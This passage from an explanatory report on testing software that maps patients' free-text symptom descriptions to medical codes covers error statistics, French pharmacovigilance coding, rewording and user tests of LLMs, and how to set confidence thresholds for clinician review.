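Suppose a tool maps 1,900 of 2,000 mentions correctly, an accuracy of 95%. Forty of the mentions are red flags, and 12 of the tool's 100 errors are missed red flags. Its recall for red flags is therefore 28 / 40, or 70%. These misses barely lower the overall accuracy because red flags are only 2% of the sample. Even if the tool had missed all 40, its accuracy would have fallen only to 93.6%.

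The 70% is uncertain because it comes from 40 cases. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated by Wilson's method, runs from about 55% to 82%, so in use the tool might miss nearly half of the red flags or fewer than one in five. The true uncertainty is larger if many mentions come from the same few patients. Those mentions are not independent tests, because a tool that misreads a patient's phrase once will probably misread it again.

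A tool that misses nothing can still leave a lot of doubt. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent cases without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% gives the highest miss rate that the result leaves plausible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. With no misses in 40 red-flag cases, the true miss rate could be as high as about 7.5%. At that rate, a practice that gets 400 red-flag mentions a year might miss 30. To support a claim that the tool misses fewer than 1%, testers need about 300 cases with no misses. If one miss occurs, the upper limit rises to roughly 4.7 divided by the number of cases, or 1.6% for 300 cases.

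The rule does not hold if the supplier fixes the tool after a miss and runs the same 300 cases again. The second run shows only that the supplier fixed those cases, so a new claim needs new cases. A result with no misses also covers only the wordings in the sample. Reworded versions of the same complaints are a separate test of whether the tool depends on particular phrases.

### Weighting errors by the harm they could do

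Some testers give each kind of error a weight for its likely harm, and add up the weighted errors. Here are two invented tools tested on the same 2,000 mentions:

| Error | Weight | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red flag missed | 20 | 12 | 2 |
| Wrong concept that sends the request to the wrong place | 5 | 8 | 28 |
| Wrong concept with no effect on care | 1 | 80 | 120 |
| Total errors | | 100 | 150 |
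| Weighted total | | 360 | 300 |

Tool A is more accurate, at 95% against 92.5%, but Tool B scores better when errors are weighted by harm. If a missed red flag counted for 5 instead of 20, Tool A would score better, with a weighted total of 180 against 270. Because the weights can change which tool does better, clinicians should set them before anyone sees the results. They should also set a separate minimum for red-flag recall, because avoiding enough trivial errors can offset a missed heart attack in a weighted total.

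### Results for different groups of patients

A tool can perform well on average but still map some groups' messages badly, such as those from people writing in a second language or older patients who use regional words. Testers should report red-flag recall for each group, but small groups make these figures very imprecise. Suppose eight of the 40 red flags came from patients writing in a second language, and the tool caught five of them (63%), compared with 23 of 32 (72%) for everyone else. The confidence interval for the first figure runs from about 31% to 86%, so the gap could easily be due to chance, but the true gap could also be much larger.

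The 5% difference that Alamoudi and colleagues suggested as a trigger for review is hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 90% to 85%, a practice would need nearly 700 red-flag mentions in each group, which one practice will never collect. Several practices using the same tool could pool their cases, or the supplier could be required to pool them. Until then, the practice should add red-flag cases from the groups it is most worried about and have a clinician read every miss, since five misses with the same cause can reveal a fault that the recall percentage doesn't show.

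### France's side-effect reports

France uses a system nationally to code patients' own reports of suspected drug side effects. Patients can submit reports through a web portal, and staff at regional pharmacovigilance centers code each one to MedDRA and decide whether it is serious. A reaction is serious if it causes death, threatens life, puts someone in hospital, leaves lasting disability or a birth defect, or is otherwise medically important. As reports from the public grew, the French medicines agency (ANSM), the centers and the company Synapse Medicine worked on software to do a first round of coding.

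Unlike most mapping tools described so far, the system classifies whole reports. For each MedDRA term, a model predicts whether the report contains that reaction. The system does not link each code to specific text, so an expert checking a code has to find the supporting words.

Létinier, Jouganous and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence for Unstructured Healthcare Data*, ran the pilot on 2,058 reports from the Bordeaux center, using 90% for training and 10% for testing. They compared several kinds of model, from logistic regression to neural networks, with a plain search for MedDRA terms. The search found only 39% of the reactions. The best model was LightGBM, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They then tested LightGBM on 187 reports from Marseille. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

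| | Bordeaux | Marseille |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions coded correctly | 703 | 240 |
| Reactions missed | 358 | 167 |
| Codes given wrongly | 190 | 185 |
| Precision | 79% | 56% |
| Recall | 66% | 59% |
| F1 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Area under the curve (AUC) | 0.93 | 0.91 |

The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a case where the reaction is present than to one where it is absent. It was above 0.9 in both cities, even though the model missed at least a third of the reactions. The reason is the same as for overall accuracy. The Bordeaux test involved 25,750 yes-or-no decisions (206 reports times 125 possible terms), and the right answer was nearly always no, so software that coded nothing would have got about 96% of them right. Létinier and colleagues point out this weakness and advise reporting the F1 score as well.

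The drop in Marseille shows the risk of testing a tool only on reports from the place where it was trained. Different experts had coded the Marseille reports, and the drugs were different too. In Bordeaux, 68% of the drugs mentioned were Levothyrox, a thyroid medicine at the center of a national controversy at the time, and the researchers limited its share in the Marseille sample. The model also used the patient's age, sex, body mass index and drugs, which raised F1 slightly, from 0.69 to 0.72. Drug data helps a model predict the usual complaints about a drug, but drug-safety staff are looking for unusual ones.

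Experts had used 593 different MedDRA terms for the Bordeaux reports, but the pilot tested only the 125 that appeared at least ten times. These terms account for about 65% of the reactions in the national database, so they represent common complaints well but leave out rare reactions. Another limitation is that the test used the experts' coding as its reference. The researchers describe human MedDRA coding as highly variable, but they lacked the qualified staff to measure how often coders agreed.

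Martin, Jouganous and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of Artificial Intelligence to Support the Automatic Coding*, repeated the work on a national scale. They used 11,633 patient reports that experts at 27 centers had coded between March 2017 and December 2020. Reports from 26 centers served for training and internal testing, and those from the remaining center for an external test. This time they also tried transformers, the type of neural network behind LLMs. The abstract gives these results for internal testing:

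| Task | Model | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying reactions | Weighted word counts with LightGBM | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Identifying reactions | XLM, a multilingual transformer | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Judging seriousness | FastText word embeddings with LightGBM | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Judging seriousness | CamemBERT, a French transformer, with LightGBM | 0.84 | 0.63 |

Simple word counts did as well as the transformers, and the external test gave consistent results. Much of the improvement over the pilot probably came from using five times as many reports, from many more centers. Seriousness remained hard to judge. If precision and recall were both 63%, the system would miss more than a third of the serious reports, and staff who read reports in the order it suggested would reach the missed ones late. The seriousness score is the more relevant one for a practice that sorts requests by urgency.

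The system went into national use in January 2021 to help with reports on COVID-19 vaccines. In April it became part of a new national application, which sorts and pre-codes reactions to ease the centers' expert work, according to ANSM's *Lancement de la nouvelle application nationale de pharmacovigilance* (2021). Synapse Medicine's *Enhancing Patient Safety* (2023) reports that center staff validate or edit every pre-coded report before it enters the national database, and that their edits are used to improve the models. Representatives of the centers, the agency, patients and industry later endorsed the same division of labor in *What place for intelligent automation and artificial intelligence* (2023), which recommends preserving human expertise and using AI tools to support it.

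Crommelynck, Grandvuillemin and colleagues (2025) report in *The enhanced national pharmacovigilance system implemented for COVID-19 vaccines in France* that the French system had analyzed 190,000 adverse events by January 2023, a quarter of them serious. This count covers the surveillance system as a whole and does not measure how accurately the software coded the events.

Martin and colleagues asked for further studies in real-life use. No published evaluation of the tool in live use seems to have followed, so the 2022 scores describe older models on reports from before the vaccine campaign. Research on the same tasks has continued. The review *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events* cites a group of models that converted free-text reaction reports into symptom codes with an F1 of about 0.99. *BERT based natural language processing for triage of adverse drug reaction reports* presents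 a model that classifies reports by seriousness from the text alone, at close to human level. More recently, Xue and colleagues tested an LLM on coding patients' side effects to MedDRA. These tests used different reports and code lists, so they don't show how the French system performs today.

All of these tests also inherit any flaws in their reference codes. *Analysis of interstitial lung disease in pharmacovigilance databases* found that MedDRA coding varies substantially over time, between countries and between types of reporter, and warns that AI could learn from historically biased databases. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* describes similar problems with the codes on reports of faulty medical devices. Codes already on file are good for training because they are plentiful and easy to obtain, but a smaller set that two people have coded afresh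 is better for testing.

The French centers' edits could supply the missing evaluation, since each one shows where an expert disagreed with the software. But an expert who accepts a plausible wrong code leaves no edit, so the edits alone would understate the error rate. The centers could correct for this by having two experts code a random sample of reports without seeing the software's suggestions, then comparing the experts' codes with those suggestions.

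## Testing with varied wording and real users

A reference coding covers a fixed set of messages, so it includes only some of the ways people word a complaint. When Meczner and colleagues let three testers choose the main complaint in their 114 written cases, all three entered the same medical complaint in only 21 cases and the same words in four. About six months later the testers repeated the task, and each matched their own earlier complaint in 33% to 57% of cases.

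A fixed set also can't show what patients left out. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of triage by LLMs, gives the example of a user who writes only "I feel dizzy." If the user also has weakness on one side of the body, they need emergency care. If they skipped a meal and quickly recovered, with no red-flag symptoms, they may need only brief self-care advice. "Dizziness" is the correct mapping in both cases, so the tool would get full marks even though the user left out the details that determine which advice is right.

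Testers can check how wording affects the tool's results by rewording messages and running them through it again. They have to watch people use the tool to learn what those people leave out.

### How to run a perturbation test

A perturbation test changes the wording of a message, keeps its meaning, and checks whether the output changes. The practice in the chest example might take 200 messages from its test set, with plenty of red-flag symptoms among them, and write several versions of each. Every version should change only one thing, so that testers know what caused any change in the output. These are invented versions of the chest message's opening words:

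| Change | New wording | Same meaning as "Tight feeling across my chest since last night"? |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | "Tite feeling accross my chest since last nite" | Yes |
| Dialect | "Me chest's been tight since last night" | Yes |
| Tone | "Oh no, my chest feels tight, since last night!" | Yes |
| Stronger tone | "My chest feels really, really tight since last night" | No, the symptom is now more severe |
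| Hedging | "I think my chest has maybe felt tight since last night" | Debatable, because some coders would label the symptom "possible" |
| Comparison | "Like a belt round my chest since last night" | Probably, but clinicians should confirm it |

An LLM can quickly write reworded versions of patients' statements, but clinicians have to check them. The safest check is for two clinicians to code each new version without seeing the original. If the concepts, context labels, severity or duration they record differ from the original reference coding, the testers should drop that version or give it its own reference coding.

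Tests should include misspellings, even though clinicians hardly notice them. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, finds that misspellings typically cause large drops in the performance of software that does nothing to counter them, though people read past them easily. Running a spelling corrector first can create other errors, because it may remove features of dialect along with the mistakes.

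Dialect is harder to imitate. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026) tests whether search software finds the right doctor's reply less often when a health question is in African American Language. The researchers had software rewrite 4,999 mainstream American English questions in the dialect, three times each because its output varied, and also used a separate set of naturally written questions. A practice could take both precautions, since a tool that handles a machine's imitation of a dialect may still fail on questions written by people who use it.

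Patients also ramble. For *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight*, Mama, Sheri and colleagues (2025) used an LLM to write 3,600 sets of three patient descriptions. Each set describes the same symptoms with no, medium or heavy "noise". In one set, the plain version mentions sensitive skin and dented nails, and a noisier version adds a childhood sunburn at the beach. Mama and colleagues built the dataset to test diagnosis, but the sunburn would be a good test of context labels, because a mapping tool should record it as past or leave it out.

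The last step is to count changed outputs. LLMs can give different answers to the same message, so the testers should also run the original messages twice. Suppose the practice tests a hedged version of each of its 200 messages:

| Compared with the first run | Outputs changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to a different wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same message, run again | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
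| Hedged version | 26 | 18 | 6 | 2 |

Accuracy falls by only 6 percentage points (12 messages) because the six corrections offset some of the new errors. Hedging changed the output for 26 messages (13%), compared with 2% when the messages were rerun unchanged. The practice should read all 26 and count separately those in which the patient's place in the queue moved, because some changes are harmless, such as a switch between two near-duplicate codes for chest tightness if the red-flag rule covers both.

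### How rewording changes LLMs' advice

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewording patient cases changed triage advice. They did not test the mapping of patients' words to medical concepts. They took 1,954 cases from Reddit health posts, cancer patients' messages, clinical reasoning tests and exam questions. GPT-4o rewrote the cases to swap the patient's gender, remove it, or make the patient sound more colorful or more uncertain. The tone changes applied only to the Reddit posts and cancer messages. The originals and rewrites totaled 6,232 scenarios.

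Ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience wrote 7,356 annotations for 2,454 of the scenarios. They answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, whether the patient should see a clinician, and whether the patient needed a test, referral or other medical resource. No physician saw two versions of the same case. Five LLMs answered the same questions, and the physicians' majority answer on the original version of each case served as the reference.

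On the original cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. With the colorful tone, accuracy dropped by about 10 points for GPT-4o and about 16 points for Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller open model.

Some rewrites may have changed the medical facts, which could change the correct advice. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority advice stayed the same. The table shows the change in accuracy from the original to the rewritten version, in percentage points, averaged over the four kinds of rewrite.

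| | Overall | Manage at home | See a clinician | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 | −0.7 | −12.5 | −19.5 |

The physicians' results were steady partly because the analysis kept only cases in which most of them gave the same answer both times. The models' drops in accuracy are more informative. Qwen had nearly matched the physicians on the original cases, so a buyer who saw only that score would not have expected a 13-point drop. MedGemma's accuracy barely changed, but it was the lowest to begin with.

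The rewrites are a weakness. One begins "My arms really sometimes hurt when I sneeze", which few patients would write. Gourabathina and colleagues also acknowledge that a rewrite could change the meaning even if the advice stays the same. This matters more for a mapping test, because a tight chest and a stabbing pain in the chest may both need an urgent visit but are different concepts. Clinicians checking rewrites for a mapping tool should therefore compare the symptoms as well as the advice.

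All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and none is close to the strongest available in late 2026, so the sizes of their drops are weak evidence of how a tool built on a newer model would perform. Models with similar starting scores dropped by very different amounts, which is a good reason to test whichever model a supplier uses and to repeat the test when the supplier changes the model.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), had a similar result. It compared four older LLMs with 36 medical students on 800 clinical texts. Changes in gender and style altered the models' recommendations more than the students'. The students often disagreed with one another, so they are a weaker benchmark than the physicians in the later study.

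The MedPerturb study also tested changes of format. An LLM turned written cases into conversations between a doctor and a patient, then summarized the patient's answers. The students over 30% more often recommended managing at home when they read the summaries than when they read the original cases, while the models' overall recommendations stayed about the same. Gourabathina and colleagues suggest that the LLM may have left out or played down relevant details. If the practice's clinicians will read a summary in place of the patient's message, the summaries need to be tested separately.

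Ramaswamy and colleagues also added words to otherwise identical cases, and found that ChatGPT Health gave less urgent advice when family or friends played down the symptoms. In all these experiments, the model that gave the advice received the full text. A system whose rules act only on codes and context labels would give the same advice for any two wordings it mapped to the same codes and labels. Its perturbation test can therefore focus on the mapping, where clinicians can see exactly which phrase caused a change.

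### Rewording complaints for symptom checkers

In March 2023, Meczner and colleagues ran an early direct test of this kind on the three symptom checkers described earlier. They took 51 complaints from 29 written cases and prepared three synonyms of each for free text and three for menus. A medical student entered the exact wording and recorded what each checker offered.

Each checker received 153 phrases. The scoring gave half credit for matching a phrase to a broader symptom, so the checker with the best score, 68%, could have recognized as few as 55 phrases exactly (36%) or as many as 104 (68%). A practice running its own test should report exact and broader matches separately.

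The researchers called this a feasibility study and declined to rank the checkers because of their ties to Healthily. They wrote the synonyms themselves and recommend that future studies ask groups of laypeople for wordings. The checkers will have changed since 2023, but the method needs few resources. A practice could ask 20 patients how they would describe a tight chest to a friend, then enter every answer into a checker.

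### When people use the models themselves

Much of what a clinician needs to know comes from the patient's account. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. In a consultation, the doctor asks questions to draw out this history, but an online form may collect only what the patient thinks to write.

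Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested what happens when people supply the information. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever methods they normally would at home, mostly internet searches. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, chose a level of care and named the conditions behind the choice.

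| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the whole scenario names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition comes up in the conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names a relevant condition afterwards | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% |
| Model given the whole scenario picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
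| Participant picks the right level of care | Below 44.2% | Below 44.2% | Below 44.2% |

Participants with an LLM did no better than the control group at choosing a level of care and were worse at naming a relevant condition. All groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

The fall from about 95% to 34% has two parts. Roughly 26 points were lost when the models worked from a conversation instead of the full scenario. In these conversations, participants gave incomplete information and models misread some of what they wrote. At least another 34 points were lost after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only 34% of them relevant, and participants were poor at picking out the right ones. Better mapping could have reduced only the first loss.

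For a triage tool, the level of care is the more important measure, and the gap between models and people was much smaller on it. The models alone averaged only 56.3%. The drop from 95% to 34% is on a different measure and overstates the effect of real users on triage.

Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's opening message left out some of the information needed. Seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked, and nine never did. With so few conversations, the true share of incomplete openings could be anywhere from about 36% to 70%. In the gallstones scenario, one participant did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

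Two other participants, both using GPT-4o, had a scenario describing bleeding around the brain. Each wrote about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The first received advice to lie down in a dark room, and the second received advice to seek emergency care. The researchers present this as inconsistency between very similar messages, but only the second participant had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic warning sign of such a bleed. A mapping tool could have coded every symptom in the first message correctly and still missed the sudden onset, because it wasn't in the message. A form with a question about how the headache began would fix this.

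These people had the full scenario to read and still left out information. Real patients know their own symptoms better but may be frightened or in pain, so they could leave out either more or less.

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. They expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but say it is unclear whether that will improve results with users. A newer model may ask better questions, which would address the omissions. People seem willing to answer them. In interviews for *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), laypeople valued a chatbot that asked for context about their health questions, even when this delayed the answer by several turns.

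A supplier may offer tests with simulated patients instead, because they are much cheaper. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the participants. The simulated users chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, more often than the real users did. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated users were right or all ten were wrong, whereas real users varied. The simulated scores only weakly predicted which scenarios real users would find hard. Simulated patients can expose obvious faults before a trial with real people, but they can't replace that trial.

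### Writing for a chatbot or for a doctor

People also seem to write differently when they think a machine will read the message. Moritz Reis and colleagues asked 500 people to write simulated reports of an unusual headache and of flu-like symptoms, and led them to believe that either an AI chatbot or a doctor would read them. They published the experiment in *Nature Health* as *Reduced Symptom Reporting Quality During Human-Chatbot Versus Human-Physician Interactions*, and the University of Würzburg describes it in *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026).

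Reports written for the chatbot were less suitable for judging urgency than those written for the doctor, even among participants who had the symptoms at the time. They were also about 10% shorter, averaging 228.7 characters against 255.6. The difference in suitability matters more, because length is a crude measure: a short report can include "sudden" and a long one can omit it. The experiment measured people's writing and did not test any software's mappings or advice.

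The researchers suggest that many people expect a machine to ignore what is particular about their case, and that doubts about its ability and about privacy may add to this. They recommend showing users examples of good descriptions and having the software ask for missing details.

This finding means that a test on the practice's old requests could overstate how well the tool will do. Patients wrote those requests expecting staff to read them, and people may write less if the new form says that software will sort their requests. Before launch, the practice could randomly show volunteers one of two notices, such as "Our software will sort your request" or "A member of our team will read your request", and compare how many important details each group mentions. Both notices have to be true of the service patients will get.

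### Running a user test

The practice should recruit testers who resemble its patients, including older people, people writing in a second language, people who rarely use online forms and people with limited health literacy. *CARE-Bench* cites a US survey in which 36% of adults had only basic or below-basic health literacy. A panel of confident internet users would miss many of the people most likely to describe a symptom in unusual words.

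Participants should write freely in the real form, on their own phones if that is what patients use. Written scenarios have a known right answer, but people may copy their wording. Short videos or spoken descriptions would reduce copying. Some participants could also describe a recent problem of their own. If anyone reports a current problem, a clinician has to read it promptly, whatever the tool returns.

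Next, the participant sees what the tool recorded, in plain words. For the chest message, the screen might show "Tight chest, since last night; possible heartburn (your suggestion); no sweating; father had a heart attack at 50". The testers should save the mappings before and after the participant corrects them, so that they can assess the mapping tool separately from the information that reaches the practice. Meczner and colleagues point out that corrections complicate scoring, because users can delete wrong symptoms and add missing ones from a menu.

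In some trials, testers should put a deliberate error on the screen, such as listing only heartburn, to see how many participants object. Few may object when the error matches their own guess. If most participants approve the wrong list, the practice can't count patients' confirmation as a safeguard. Testers have to explain the error before each participant leaves, so that nobody takes away false advice.

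Finally, the participant says what they would do next, and the testers score each stage separately:

| Stage | Question | Standard for scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Did the person mention the important facts? | The scenario |
| Mapping | Did the tool code what the person wrote? | Clinicians' coding of that message |
| Correction | Did the person fix any errors on the screen? | The same coding |
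| Decision | Did the person choose the right level of care? | Clinicians' agreed answer for the scenario |

If a participant never mentions when a symptom such as tightness began, the tool has not made a mapping error, but the form may need another question. Precision and recall are the usual measures for the mapping stage.

If the practice scores the mapping and the decision for the same people, it can also calculate the rates of under-triage with and without a mapping error, which few studies measure. It can then use the earlier formula to estimate how much under-triage comes from mapping errors.

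That estimate assumes the two groups are otherwise alike, but people who describe symptoms vaguely may also be worse at judging urgency. A stronger design gives everyone the same scenario and message, then randomly shows each person either the correct mappings or a list with one error, along with the resulting advice. Any difference in their decisions beyond chance then comes from the error. The practice also needs a group that uses its existing form without the tool, since a tool that maps well may still not improve patients' decisions.

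## Deciding which mappings a clinician must check

Testing shows a practice roughly how often its tool is wrong, but not which of today's mappings are wrong. The practice therefore has to decide which mappings a clinician will check, and whether that happens before or after the mappings affect a patient.

### Four levels of supervision

CIOMS takes three terms for human oversight from the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI. *Human-in-the-loop* means a person can intervene each time the system makes a decision. *Human-on-the-loop* means people help design the system and monitor it, but the system runs with more autonomy. *Human-in-command* means people oversee the system as a whole and decide when and how to use it, or whether to use it at all. Sources define these terms differently, so a supplier who promises a "human in the loop" should have to specify who sees which mappings,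 and when.

| Arrangement | Closest CIOMS term | When it is defensible |
|---|---|---|
| A clinician approves every mapping before it takes effect | Human-in-the-loop | The tool is new to the practice, or one wrong mapping could delay urgent care |
| A clinician checks selected mappings, and the rest take effect at once | Human-in-the-loop for the selected mappings, human-on-the-loop for the rest | Tests on the practice's own messages show that the selection catches most dangerous errors, and another safeguard covers the rest |
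| A clinician audits a sample afterwards | Human-on-the-loop | Staff can correct a wrong mapping later without harm to anyone |
| Clinicians only set the rules | Human-in-command | No decision about an individual depends on the output, and a risk assessment supports leaving it unchecked |

A researcher indexing forum posts could justify using either of the last two arrangements, but a practice that sorts requests by urgency needs one of the first two. CIOMS recommends reviewing heavily at first, then gradually reducing review as results on preset measures build confidence. After a change to the system, it favors concentrating checks on whatever changed. For example, if a supplier alters how its tool handles chest symptoms, the practice could return those mappings to full review without increasing review of the others.

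Wu, Xu and colleagues at the FDA (2026), in *Does generative AI mean the “end of history” for pharmacovigilance automation?*, suggest judging whether a task suits automation by how standardized the input is, how easily someone can verify the output, how much error the task can tolerate and how far it relies on clinical judgment. By these measures, software can check on its own that a code exists, but a person should decide whether "pressure" in the chest means tightness or pain. They also want an explicit rule for disagreements between the model and the reviewer. In a medical practice, the clinician's answer should stand, and the practice should keep the tool's original answer on file.

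### What a confidence score means

Many tools give each mapping a score, and a practice can send the low-scoring ones to a clinician. The score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the tool is right. Of 200 mappings with a score of 0.9, about 180 should be correct. If only 150 are, the tool is overconfident.

Some scores are not probabilities. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a benchmark of artificial patient records, discards any SNOMED CT code that an LLM proposes and searches for the concept instead. If exact and near-exact matching fail, it accepts the concept with the nearest embedding, provided the cosine similarity is at least 0.70 for a diagnosis or 0.65 for a finding. A similarity of 0.70 does not mean that a mapping has a 70% chance of being correct, so measuring how often mappings with that score are correct requires a comparison with reference coding.

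Even a calibrated score can be useless for choosing which mappings to review. If a tool is right 95% of the time and gives every mapping a score of 0.95, its scores are perfectly calibrated but can't help a clinician find the errors. Choosing mappings by score works only if wrong mappings tend to score lower than right ones.

The practice must then set a threshold, the score below which a person takes over. *Managing Map Cardinality in Automatic Disease Classification Mapping* (2026) shows how much the threshold matters when software links one list of disease codes to another. At a threshold of 0.95, only 24% to 54% of codes received a mapping, depending on the disease category and mapping direction. At 0.65, between 93% and 100% did, but many more of the mappings were wrong.

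No threshold can rescue a tool that is usually wrong about some kind of text. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, use a simple limit to show this:

accuracy of accepted mappings ≤ min(1, p / c)

Here p is the share of all mappings that are right, and c is the share that the practice accepts without review. Suppose a tool maps about 40% of dialect phrases correctly and the practice accepts 80% of those mappings without review. Even if the scores ranked every right mapping above every wrong one, only half of the accepted mappings would be right (p / c = 0.4 / 0.8).

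Jiang and colleagues also found that two questions may need different scores. One is whether the tool's first choice is right, and the other is whether any concept on its list fits. They treat each candidate's score as the sum of a part b, which all candidates for that phrase share, and a part r, which is the candidate's own. The gap between the top two candidates is then

(b + r₁) − (b + r₂) = r₁ − r₂

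The shared part, b, cancels out. This can help with the first question, because b may vary for reasons unrelated to which candidate is right. But b can also be the evidence that no candidate fits. For "just not right in myself", every candidate may score low while one still scores clearly higher than the rest.

They tested this on 12,741 mentions from a standard biomedical test set. With a keyword search tool, the gap was better than the top score at separating right first choices from wrong ones. With SapBERT, the two did about equally well. They then hid a quarter of the terminology, so that about 26% of mentions had no right answer. With SapBERT, the gap was worse than the top score at identifying those mentions. They also proved that it is impossible to tell from scores alone, without known right answers, which of the two will work better. A supplier therefore can't choose between them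 using only the scores from a practice's live messages.

Buyers may find little published evidence on how well a given model abstains. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), which tests LLMs on multiple-choice medical questions, describes abstention as largely missing from current evaluations.

### A thousand mappings a day

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 mappings a day and 50 are wrong. The practice sends the 200 with the lowest confidence scores to a clinician, who spends 30 seconds on each, or 100 minutes in all. These 200 include 35 of the errors, whereas a random 200 would include only about ten. The other 15 errors are not checked.

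Suppliers can describe this result in several ways. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) defines *coverage* as the share of cases the system handles without review, here 80%, and *selective accuracy* as the share of those cases it gets right, here 785 of 800, or 98.1%. *Just how sure are you?* (2026), which tests models on questions about medical images, reports the share of errors that fall below the threshold, here 35 of 50, or 70%. Even with 98.1% selective accuracy, the 15 errors left unreviewed each day add up to 3,900 over 260 working days. A buyer should ask for all three figures.

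Moving the threshold changes both the workload and the number of errors that get through. The other rows in this table are also invented:

| Mappings reviewed | Clinician's time | Errors covered | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 minutes | 24 | 26 |
| 200 | 100 minutes | 35 | 15 |
| 400 | 200 minutes | 43 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 500 minutes | 50 | 0 |

Checking the last 600 mappings, which contain seven errors, takes five hours. That time is well spent if the errors include a missed heart attack, but not if all seven are mix-ups between near-duplicate codes. The table optimistically assumes that the clinician corrects every error they see.

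Thirty seconds per mapping is realistic for short phrases. In *Development and Validation of Human-AI Collaborative Workflow in SNOMED CT Mapping* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), three health information managers at a Seoul hospital coded 2,261 phrases from clinicians' notes, averaging 0.53 minutes per phrase when software suggested concepts and 1.57 minutes without it. Half of the phrases had only one or two words, so a patient's message would probably take longer to read, though one reading would cover all of its mappings.

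The 15 errors that escape review are in mappings to which the tool gave high confidence scores. The score often covers only the choice of concept, not the context label, such as whose illness it is. In "My dad had a heart attack at 50", the words "heart attack" match myocardial infarction almost perfectly, so the mapping may score very high even if the tool records the illness as the patient's own.

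The tool gives no score to a mention it misses. If it maps the chest message only to heartburn, that mapping may well score high, and the tight chest will not appear in the review queue. The 50 errors in the example also exclude missed mentions, because the example counts only mappings the tool made.

### Rules that ignore confidence

A practice can cover some of these gaps by always sending certain messages to a clinician, whatever the tool's scores.

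| Always review | What triggers the review | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Possible red flags | A word search of the message, plus any red-flag concept the tool finds | A single miss could be fatal |
| Children | Date of birth in the patient's record | A parent usually writes, so labels for whose symptom it is are less reliable |
| Pregnancy | The record and a question on the form | A correctly mapped symptom may need a more urgent response |
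| Unmapped text | A message, or a whole sentence, with no mapping | A missed mention has no score |
| Several complaints in one phrase | Lists and words such as "and" | Tools often lose or merge one of them |
| Rarely used concepts | A count of how often the tool has assigned each concept | Some tools' errors cluster there |

Most of these triggers, like the search for "chest" in the hazard table, do not depend on the tool's mappings. The practice's intended-use statement excludes children, but parents may use the form for them anyway, and the rule would catch those requests. The rule on unmapped text has to be fairly narrow because almost every message contains some words with no medical meaning.

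Some evidence supports the last two rules, though none of it comes from patients' messages. Del-Pinto and colleagues found that both clinicians and software coded far less accurately when one line contained several diagnoses. The rule on rare concepts matters most for tools that let an LLM write codes from memory, because Hier and colleagues found failures on little-used terms.

Suppose these rules select 150 of the day's 1,000 mappings, and 40 of those are already among the 200 least certain. The clinician then has 110 more to check, which takes another 55 minutes. If those 110 include nine of the 15 confident errors, six remain. A daily audit of 50 random mappings from the 690 still unreviewed would find one such error about every two or three days. Over several months, that is enough to estimate the error rate, but the audit would protect very few patients.

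Staff may also assume an unreviewed mapping is safe. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment in which clinicians missed more diagnoses when an AI system withheld its output than when they had no AI, because they took the missing output as a sign that nothing was wrong. A screen should therefore mark unreviewed mappings as "not checked".

Confidence thresholds can also disadvantage people who write little. The rare-disease ranking tool that Jiang and colleagues tested never marked its first choice as confident for the 217 patients with only one or two recorded findings. That choice was right for 19.4% of them, not much below the 24.0% for patients with eight to eleven findings. If a mapping tool behaved similarly, most short messages would go to review, and the people who wrote them would wait longer if the review queue moved slowly.

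### WHODrug Koda

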